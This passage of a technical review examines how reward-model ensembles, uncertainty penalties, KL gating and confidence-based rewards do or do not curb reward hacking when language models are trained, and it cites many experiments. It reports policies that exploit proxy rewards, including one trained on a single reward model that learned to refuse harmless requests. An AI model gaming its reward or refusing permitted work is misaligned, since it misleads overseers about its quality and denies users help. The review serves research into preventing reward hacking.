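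The same mathematics predicts that weak optimisation makes any kind of outcome more frequent if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with. Most of the robot's early attempts were obvious failures with low scores, so successes and wrong-drawer errors both scored above average and should have become more frequent. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer errors by 10.9. Across nine such studies, the rule correctly predicted whether acting on the wrong object would become more common, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. Optimising more gently only slowed the growth of these errors.

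They tested rewards, not uncertainty penalties, but a developer could check a penalty in a similar way by sampling responses from the current policy, having people rate them, and computing the covariance between the ratings and the uncertainty readings. The robot check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

The result of such a check depends on which responses go into it. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer error only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. An uncertainty reading could similarly pass a general test by flagging garbled responses while missing plausible errors. After some training, the policy rarely produces garbled responses, so the covariance depends on the plausible ones.

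### When confidence strengthens optimisation

Instead of subtracting from the score, a safeguard can adjust how hard training pushes on it. It lowers $\beta$ when the reward model is confident, so that the policy moves further from its starting point, and raises $\beta$ when the model is unsure. Write $k = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation. The derivation above then gives

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$$

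In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive this result for a soft version of best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ samples at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. When true quality rises and then falls, they call the point where the covariance reaches zero the hacking threshold. They also prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation strengthens, so once it starts to fall, optimising harder will not raise it again.

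A proxy can correlate well with true reward before training and still have such a threshold. The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes a correlation between proxy and true reward that holds under the base policy but breaks down under optimisation. In an invented example, a starting policy gives 60% plain responses with quality and score 0, 39% good responses with quality and score 1, and 1% exploits with quality −1 and score 3. The correlation between quality and score is 0.72. Lowering $\beta$ from 4 to 2 raises expected quality from 0.43 to 0.46. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts expected quality from 0.46 to −0.15, because exploits then make up 54% of responses. A gate that halves $\beta$ when the reward model is confident would raise quality slightly in the first case and lower it sharply in the second, even if the model's confidence were the same in both.

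Whether a gate on the KL coefficient $\beta$ "amplifies" reward hacking also depends on the baseline. A constant $\beta$ is itself a safeguard, so the gate may allow less reward hacking than training without a KL penalty but more than training with a fixed one. A subtractive penalty has only one baseline, because a constant uncertainty reading lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged, which is equivalent to having no safeguard.

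He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *GARDO*. They trained an image generator and applied the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the most doubtful rewards. They measured doubt by comparing the proxy's ranking of an image within its batch with the average ranking by two other reward models. The table shows their results after 2,000 steps on a task that rewards images for matching complex prompts. HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences, was not used in the training or the gate.

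| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Gated KL penalty | 0.95 | 8.61 |

The gate matched the proxy score reached with no penalty and reduced the damage, but it allowed more damage than the fixed penalty did, and quality on this measure fell below that of the starting model. The gated version also reset its reference model to the current policy from time to time, so the gate may not be responsible for the whole difference. Comparing the two after equal numbers of steps is also not quite fair to the gate, because the fixed penalty had raised the proxy score much less by then. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed KL penalty acted much like stopping early, which may explain some of the fixed penalty's advantage here. A better test would compare the two at the same proxy score.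 In another version, He and colleagues added a bonus for diverse images, which raised the HPSv3 score to 9.27.

### When confidence multiplies the reward

A third design multiplies the score by a weight that falls as uncertainty rises. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which takes this approach, reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple grid worlds. If the weight is $1 - \lambda u$, the effect of a slightly larger $\lambda$ on expected quality is

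$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\,u\,r)$$

The reading now matters only in combination with the score. In the three-response example, weights of $1-u$ lower expected quality from −0.27 to −0.41, again because C escapes the discount. Giving every response the average weight, 0.57, instead raises expected quality to −0.17. A constant weight has the same effect as a higher $\beta$, and in this example any weakening of optimisation helps. A gate could therefore do better than no safeguard simply because its weights average less than one. Only a comparison with a constant weight shows whether the reading contributes anything.

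Multiplying a score by a confidence weight also makes the result depend on where the score's zero lies, which is arbitrary in a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the model's predictions nor the effect of a subtractive penalty, but it does change the effect of a multiplicative gate. If a doubtful response has a score of −4, a weight of 0.5 raises the score to −2, so the gate rewards the response for being doubtful. If all scores are large and positive, the weight affects the result more than the differences in score do.

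When scores are positive, the policy gets more reward for responses with higher confidence weights. Suppose two responses both score 2 but have confidence weights of 0.9 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the gate multiplies the odds of the higher-confidence response by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, even though the reward model rates them equally. This is useful if confidence correlates with quality. Otherwise the gate adds a second proxy that the policy can exploit separately from the reward model's score.

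### Readings that drift during training

The derivations so far assume that each response keeps the same reading throughout training. This holds for a frozen reward model, where the policy can lower its average reading only by producing different responses. If the reading depends on the policy itself, there is another way. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $u_\theta$ for a reading that changes with them. The gradient of the penalised reward is then

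$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r - \lambda u_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\lambda u_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta u_\theta\big]$$

The first term changes which responses the policy produces. The second term changes the readings for responses the policy already produces, so it can raise the reward without improving any response. An algorithm that treats rewards as fixed numbers omits the second term, but its updates may still shift the readings as a side effect.

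Drift can sometimes make an uncertainty penalty more effective. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that outputs a normal distribution over rewards for each response. The paper measures a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses the policy has recently produced. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.32 if their means are three points apart. An overrated response that scores far above the rest can therefore get a low uncertainty reading at first, unless the model also gives it a wide distribution. As the policy produces more responses like it, their distributions overlap with one another, so their uncertainty readings rise and the penalty starts to discourage them.

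Sun and colleagues also tested a frozen uncertainty reading by reversing a growing share of the preference labels before training the reward model. The model's uncertainty rose until about half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. They rightly consider this the correct behaviour for a measure of label noise, but it means that a safeguard based on this measure gets low uncertainty readings when the labels are consistently wrong.

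There is less evidence on how much ordinary reward hacking distorts a policy's own confidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Afterwards, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, which was not a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.38$). The model had tended to resist the wrong answers before training. Longer or stronger training might have a larger effect, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

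### Errors that need no penalty

A natural goal for an uncertainty penalty is to discount every score that may be wrong. This goes too far, because some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards responses with above-average rewards. In the simplest version of their model, each response $y$ has an adjustable number, its logit, which determines its probability. The logit grows at the rate

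$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

An error in a response's score is usually benign if the incorrect score is below the policy's initial average reward, because training then doesn't make the response more likely. The exception is when the response is top-quality. Errors on very unlikely responses are also benign, because the factor $\pi(y)$ keeps their influence small.

An error in the proxy reward can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. At the start, the mediocre response's logit grows about 89 times as fast as the best response's, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre response and progress towards the best one stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts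 out rare enough. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids the delay. The harmful errors are high scores for bad responses, which lead to reward hacking, and middling scores for bad but common responses, which cause the same kind of stalling.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple linear policy and exact gradients. They also used the theory to build measures of reward-model accuracy that ignore errors likely to be benign. These usually predicted the results of training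 better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

The categories can disagree with the covariance condition because they describe the path of training, while the condition describes the policy at the end of it. In the earlier example, the exploits that make up 1% of responses would count as benign early in training, but they make up 54% of responses in the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$. The proof that errors on rare responses are negligible covers only a limited training time, which can be longer when the responses are rarer. Best-of-n has no such protection, because a large enough sample will contain rare responses and the method selects the response with the highest score.

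An uncertainty penalty could introduce a harmful error even when the reward model's scores are all correct. Excellent responses may be rare under the starting policy, and therefore unlike the data used to train the reward model or its uncertainty measure. A penalty on unusual responses would then lower their scores while leaving those of common, mediocre responses almost unchanged. This would add to the advantage that mediocre responses already have from being common, and a strong enough penalty would make even a fully optimized policy favor them.

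## Penalising responses on which reward models disagree

Whether an uncertainty penalty helps depends on the measure of uncertainty it uses, and the most common measure is disagreement among reward models. Developers train several reward models, average their scores for each response, and lower the average when the scores are far apart. Since 2023, researchers have tested this penalty in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In some experiments it eliminated overoptimisation, while in others it did no better than a plain average. The results seem to depend mainly on how much the reward models have in common and how the experiment measures true quality.

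### Ways to estimate reward uncertainty

A standard reward model outputs a single score, with no indication of how reliable it is. Researchers have used six main methods to estimate that reliability.

| Method | How it works | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Train several reward models with different random seeds | Spread of their scores |
| LoRA adapters | Freeze one model and train several small sets of changes to its weights | Spread of the scores |
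| Small heads | Train several small networks on one frozen model's internal features | Spread of the scores |
| Dropout | Run one model many times, switching off random features each time | Spread of the scores |
| Bayesian last layer | Work out which final-layer weights are plausible given the training data | Spread of the rewards those weights imply |
| Predicted mean and variance | Train one model to output a distribution over rewards | Width of the distribution, or its overlap with others |

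Separate models take the most compute to train and run. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used five sets of adapters and trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model.

These readings mostly measure how firmly the training data settle the reward, which is a separate matter from whether the reward is right. The Bayesian last layer makes the distinction clear. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of features, $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the version tested by *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, the reading is

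$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \epsilon I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The uncertainty is high when a response has features on which the compared responses rarely differed. Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ leaves every term in the sum unchanged, so the uncertainty doesn't depend on which response people preferred. Reversing all the annotators' choices would change the sign of every reward without changing any uncertainty.

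A model that predicts its own variance does use the labels. Sun and colleagues train one to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is then the logistic function averaged over the possible differences in reward. If the predicted means favour the response that people chose by two points, the model gives that choice a probability of 88% with no variance. The probability drops to about 78% if the difference has a standard deviation of 2, so training reduces the variance. If the means favour the rejected response by two points, the same standard deviation raises the probability of the chosen response from 12% to about 22%, so training increases the variance. The predicted variance therefore grows where predictions contradict the labels, which helps explain why uncertainty fell in the earlier label-reversal test once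 most of the labels were wrong.

### Three rules and their common formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With $r_i$ for the score from model $i$, $\bar r$ for the mean and $s^2$ for the variance, the three rules are

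$$\bar r \qquad\qquad \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \bar r - \lambda s^2$$

The last two need scores on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the zero point of these scores is arbitrary and can differ between models and prompts. This doesn't affect which response has the highest mean, but the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest zero. They fix this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

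Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. It uses the imaginary adversary from the previous section, who replaces the believed distribution of rewards, $p$, with a worse one, $Q$, and pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is whatever remains after the adversary's best move:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

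Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expression in braces equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Only the divergence depends on $Q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero at $Q = Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, moving becomes free and the formula gives the lowest score. Between these extremes, expanding in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

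$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all the terms after the variance vanish, which leaves the third rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The scores from a real ensemble can be far from normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

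| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At $\beta = 1$ the variance rule is too lenient because it ignores how lopsided the scores are. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model, and Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a reward that low.

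The formula is easier to interpret if training uses the same $\beta$ for its KL penalty. Training on a single reward model then multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Averaging the scores replaces this factor with the geometric mean of the models' factors, the exact formula uses their harmonic mean, and the worst-case rule uses the smallest. If every model gives the response the same score, all three are equal.

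Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which corresponds to the arithmetic mean of the same factors and in which uncertainty raises the reward. They treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and average over the possible rewards. Uncertainty about a reward therefore does not justify a penalty without the further concern that optimisation will favour responses whose rewards are too high.

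The mean is nearly optimal when the KL penalty is strong, the lowest score is appropriate when a reward model might be arbitrarily wrong, and the variance rule assumes a roughly normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues use one $\beta$ for both the policy and the adversary only for simplicity, so $1/(2\beta)$ is just a default. The result can be no better than the uncertainty estimate, and small ensembles give a poor estimate. With five models, the sampling error in the variance is about 71% of its value. Standard training adds to the problem by recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

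### Experiments in which the penalty worked

The strongest early evidence comes from Coste and colleagues, who followed the basic design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses and, in the main experiments, trained five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on those labels. The proxies had the same training data and differed only in its order and in the random starting weights of their output layer. In one version, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

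With best-of-n sampling up to $n$ = 12,500, all three rules achieved higher final gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean still overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the worst-case and variance rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold score.

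Disagreement among the proxies also grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean with noisy labels, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. This is consistent with the policy exploiting individual proxies. However, penalising disagreement lowers it whether or not quality improves, so the gold scores are better evidence.

The design favours ensembles in one respect, because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the results. Apart from the deliberate mistakes, the labels therefore had no bias relative to the measure of quality. This left the proxies no shared bias to learn, such as the preference for long answers that human labels may contain.

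Zhai and colleagues found that LoRA adapters trained in the usual way were too similar to measure uncertainty usefully. Uncertainty rose quickly early in policy training, so it barely separated good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. To make the adapters differ, Zhai and colleagues stacked one weight matrix from each and trained the adapters to increase the stack's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Identical adapters would add no independent rows to the stack, so favouring a larger norm encourages each adapter to learn something new. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward model rose from 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71.0% with plain adapters and 72.0% with diverse ones.

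Even with the more diverse ensemble, a policy trained on the mean score to summarise Reddit posts clearly overoptimised. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed the overoptimisation in runs with four random seeds, and the gold score rose even though the proxy score fell. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model had labelled the training data for this task. For a second task, answering questions, people labelled the data, but the gold model had been trained on data from the same collection, so a bias in those labels could have affected both the proxies and the gold model.

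Sun and colleagues used a measure of quality less connected to the labels. They trained reward models on four public preference datasets, then used those models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The table shows each run's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred. The policy's win rate before training was 14.6%.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Step |
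|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five scores | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Predicted mean minus overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ordinary ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but hardly changed the peak, and two of the three peaked below the single model. The method with a predicted distribution did better on both the delay and the peak. Its penalty uses the overlap measure from the previous section, which gave better results than the predicted standard deviation. Without a penalty, the method performed about as well as a single model, while a penalty weight of 50 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues tried several weights for their own penalty but took the ensemble's fixed weight of 0.5 from earlier work, so the comparison may favour their method.

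They also tested whether each uncertainty measure was higher on unfamiliar material. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. Their own measure was lower for chat than for the rest. This is an advantage, but the test was easy, because an answer that exploits a reward model may be ordinary English on an ordinary topic. For instance, the policy they trained against a single reward model learned to refuse harmless requests.

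### Five errors that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how differences in training affect how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

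On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on the responses that optimisation selected. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate its choice, while models from other runs gave it clearly lower scores. Two models from different runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

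Varying the pretraining seed produced better ensembles than varying only the fine-tuning seed. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90% with five pretraining seeds. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run share the features learned in that run and tend to extrapolate from them in the same way, while different pretraining seeds produce different features. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, and subtracting the standard deviation helped only slightly, and only with the smaller summarisation models.

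These win rates come from a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the responses with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. With this judge, ensembles still beat single models, but more reward hacking appeared in reinforcement learning.

They also identified five specific changes in the trained policies that ensembles failed to prevent.

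| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list format rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries doubled in length | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Overlap with the source text doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| Factually accurate summaries | Summaries became much shorter | Not applicable |
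| Factually accurate summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers | Not applicable |

The errors probably have different causes. The labels slightly favoured length and copying, and every reward model learned this preference, which optimisation then exaggerated. The reward models for factual accuracy were trained on judgements about whether one text supports another, not on preference data. A short summary with no numbers contains little that can be wrong, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all these models gave such summaries high scores for that reason. The list format is harder to explain, because it was equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models must have learned to favour it indirectly.

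Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these changes for an ensemble that used the mean, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well a penalty would have worked. For the list format, policies trained on three of the five individual models reached about 50%, as did the policy trained on the ensemble. If the other two models gave lists lower scores, a worst-case rule might have reduced the problem. For the other four changes, every member showed the same trend, so a rule based on disagreement would have had less disagreement to detect.

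An earlier study had already cast doubt on disagreement as a measure of error. Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons people should label next. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, this worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, which is consistent with the later results on pretraining seeds. The weak relation to error is a particular problem for a penalty, but even if disagreement predicted the size of errors well, a penalty would also lower the scores of underrated responses, making those scores less accurate.

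### A comparison of uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates rather than the policies trained with them. It compares four estimation methods: 20 small heads, eight LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The base models were general Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models already trained to predict preferences. Each method judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

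Each method puts an interval around a response's score, with a width proportional to the estimated uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses in a pair don't overlap. The confident-and-wrong rate is the share of all pairs for which the prediction is confident but incorrect. These pairs matter most for a penalty, because the score is wrong and the uncertainty estimate gives little reason to distrust it. The rate depends partly on the scale chosen for the intervals, since wider intervals reduce the number of confident predictions, both correct and incorrect.

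*RewardUQ* combines the results into one ranking score. With $W$ for overall accuracy, $C_T$ for the share of pairs that are confident and right, and $C_F$ for the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}$$

A high score doesn't guarantee few confident errors. For example, two models could both be 80% accurate and score 0.46, even though one is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5%, while the other is confidently right on 60% and confidently wrong on 9.3%. Scoring them equally may be reasonable for choosing which data to label, but a policy trained against the second model would have nearly twice as many confident errors to exploit.

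The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of base model affected the results more than the choice of method. Both the Bayesian last layer and the small heads use a frozen model's features, and both improved considerably when that model had already learned to predict preferences.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The confident-and-wrong rate fell more slowly than the confident-and-right rate rose. But the evidence on overconfidence is mixed. Among the models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that were examined more closely, the smaller ones tended to be slightly overconfident when they made a firm prediction. At large scale, the small-head ensemble clearly failed on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its confidence bounds becoming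 much less reliable.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of training. Its results therefore apply to fixed pairs of responses that were not selected for high scores. A method that makes few confident errors on these pairs could make many on the responses a policy learns to produce. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments, where reward models with nearly equal test accuracy diverged under optimisation.

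### An audit of every panel of five judges

An ensemble may beat a single reward model because it has more members or because it includes a better one. Afrin and Shihab separated these explanations by testing all 31 panels that five judges can form, including single judges. Every panel chose from the same answers to school mathematics problems, up to 32 per problem, and the researchers checked each choice against a known solution. They tuned the rules on separate problems and used 120 others for the final test.

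On the full panel with 32 candidates, the plain mean chose a correct answer on 12 problems (10.0%) and the uncertainty-penalised rule on 13 (10.8%). The best single judge scored 7.5%. None of the five alternatives to the mean was clearly better or worse on this measure. The 95% interval for the difference between the penalised rule and the mean ran from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a useful gain.

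Adding judges had a clearer effect. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced score inflation, the amount by which the winner's score overstated its quality, by 0.107 on the judges' common scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The penalty did not add to this benefit. All the alternatives to the mean inflated scores more than the mean did, except a rule that weights judges according to the covariance of their errors.

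The audit's conditions were unusual, in that the 360-million-parameter model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time and 41% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the candidates. With so few correct answers, even large differences between rules would be hard to detect. The answers also came from a fixed model, so the audit doesn't cover a policy that adapts to the judges.

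### Which errors the penalty removes

A disagreement penalty works best on errors that arise by chance, such as those from the random seed or the order of the data, because these differ between models. Errors from pretraining differ in this way only if the models come from separate pretraining runs. The penalty does little about a bias in the labels, since all the models learn it.

Errors of extrapolation are in between, and the exact form of the penalty matters for them. Suppose several reward models have learned to favour longer answers, and let $x$ be the amount by which an answer exceeds the average training length, in standard deviations. Each model's score rises in a straight line with $x$, and the slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\delta$. The models' mean score is then $x$ and its variance is $\delta^2 x^2$, so the variance rule gives

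$$x - \lambda \delta^2 x^2$$

This peaks at $x = 1/(2\lambda\delta^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the peak is at $x = 4$ if the models disagree strongly about the slope ($\delta = 0.5$). If they largely agree ($\delta = 0.1$), it is at $x = 100$, which no realistic answer would reach. Subtracting the standard deviation, as Zhai and colleagues do, gives $(1 - \lambda\delta)\,x$ instead, so longer answers always score higher when $\lambda\delta$ is below 1. The worst-case rule has the same problem whenever every slope is positive.

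Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measuring distance from the preference data directly, because that measure can rise even when all the reward models agree. Examples include the Bayesian last layer and the feature-prediction error that Yu and colleagues use. Such a measure might catch a summary of extreme length, but it would be less likely to catch the list format, because about 8% of the answers in the preference data already had it. Only the frequency of lists was abnormal. Eisenstein and colleagues discovered this by counting lists across many responses, which a measure computed from one response at a time cannot do.

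## Weighting or replacing reward with the model's own confidence

The penalties described so far use uncertainty estimates from a reward model or other evaluators. Training can also use the policy's own confidence, so that an answer's reward depends on how sure the model was when it wrote it. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics, where a program can check final answers against known solutions. Some methods keep this check and use confidence to adjust the resulting reward. Others remove it, so the training signal comes entirely from the model's own output.

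Most of these designs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers each question several times, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Only comparisons within the group matter, so an answer with a reward of −0.3 becomes more likely if the rest of the group got −0.9.

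### A verifier sets the sign

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, keep the most outside information. They measure the model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

The reward is $+s$ if the answer is correct and $-s$ if it is wrong, where $s$ is the model's confidence. A low-confidence correct answer earns less than a confident one, and a confident mistake receives the largest penalty. Multiplying a reward by confidence normally encourages the policy to become more confident, but here the verifier reverses that incentive for wrong answers.

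The reversal causes a different problem on hard questions. The table shows an invented group of seven answers, only one of them correct.

| Answers | Confidence | Reward | Reward minus mean | Clipped reward | Clipped reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.57 | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| 4 wrong, unsure | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.17 each | −0.8 | −0.2 each |
| 2 wrong, confident | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.63 each | −0.9 | −0.3 each |

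Without clipping, the four low-confidence wrong answers together are reinforced more (0.69) than the correct answer (0.57), so the policy can drift towards such answers. In a test with an algorithm related to GRPO, the model soon produced only wrong answers, and its confidence fell by several orders of magnitude.

ConfClip prevents this by limiting how much confidence can change the reward. Correct answers get between $1-\epsilon$ and 1, and wrong answers get between −1 and $-(1-\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. In a group of up to ten answers with at least one correct, no wrong answer can then have a positive advantage. But if every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences in reward, and training can still encourage the least confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider some of this useful because it pushes the model to explore when it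 is failing.

The gains over plain GRPO were modest. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.1% to 64.3%, and its average success rate on a harder competition rose from 1.8% to 5.2%.

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier to decide whether to reward or penalise confidence. The method rewards certainty on questions that the policy gets right more than 60% of the time and penalises it on harder ones. It beat GRPO by 2.9 points on one year's competition problems and by 1.3 on the next year's. It also beat versions that always rewarded certainty or always penalised it. This fits the earlier covariance condition that rewarding confidence helps only where confident answers tend to be better, since the verifier gives some indication of where that is.

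### A majority vote replaces the label

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the verifier. The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

Replacing the reward with a signal from the model itself can work almost as well as training on true answers. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the MATH problems and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. TTRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.0% to 35.6%, compared with 36.1% for GRPO with true answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, TTRL raised accuracy from 39.2% to 43.7%, compared with 43.8% for GRPO. But these figures come from the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy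 in each run, so true answers still determined which checkpoint to keep.

The vote helps when the right answer is already the most common one, but otherwise training reinforces the mistake. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. In each round, the model samples seven answers, and training doubles the odds of the most common one. The table shows what happens if the wrong answer keeps winning.

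| Rounds completed | Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that it wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | 75% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 98% | over 99.99% |

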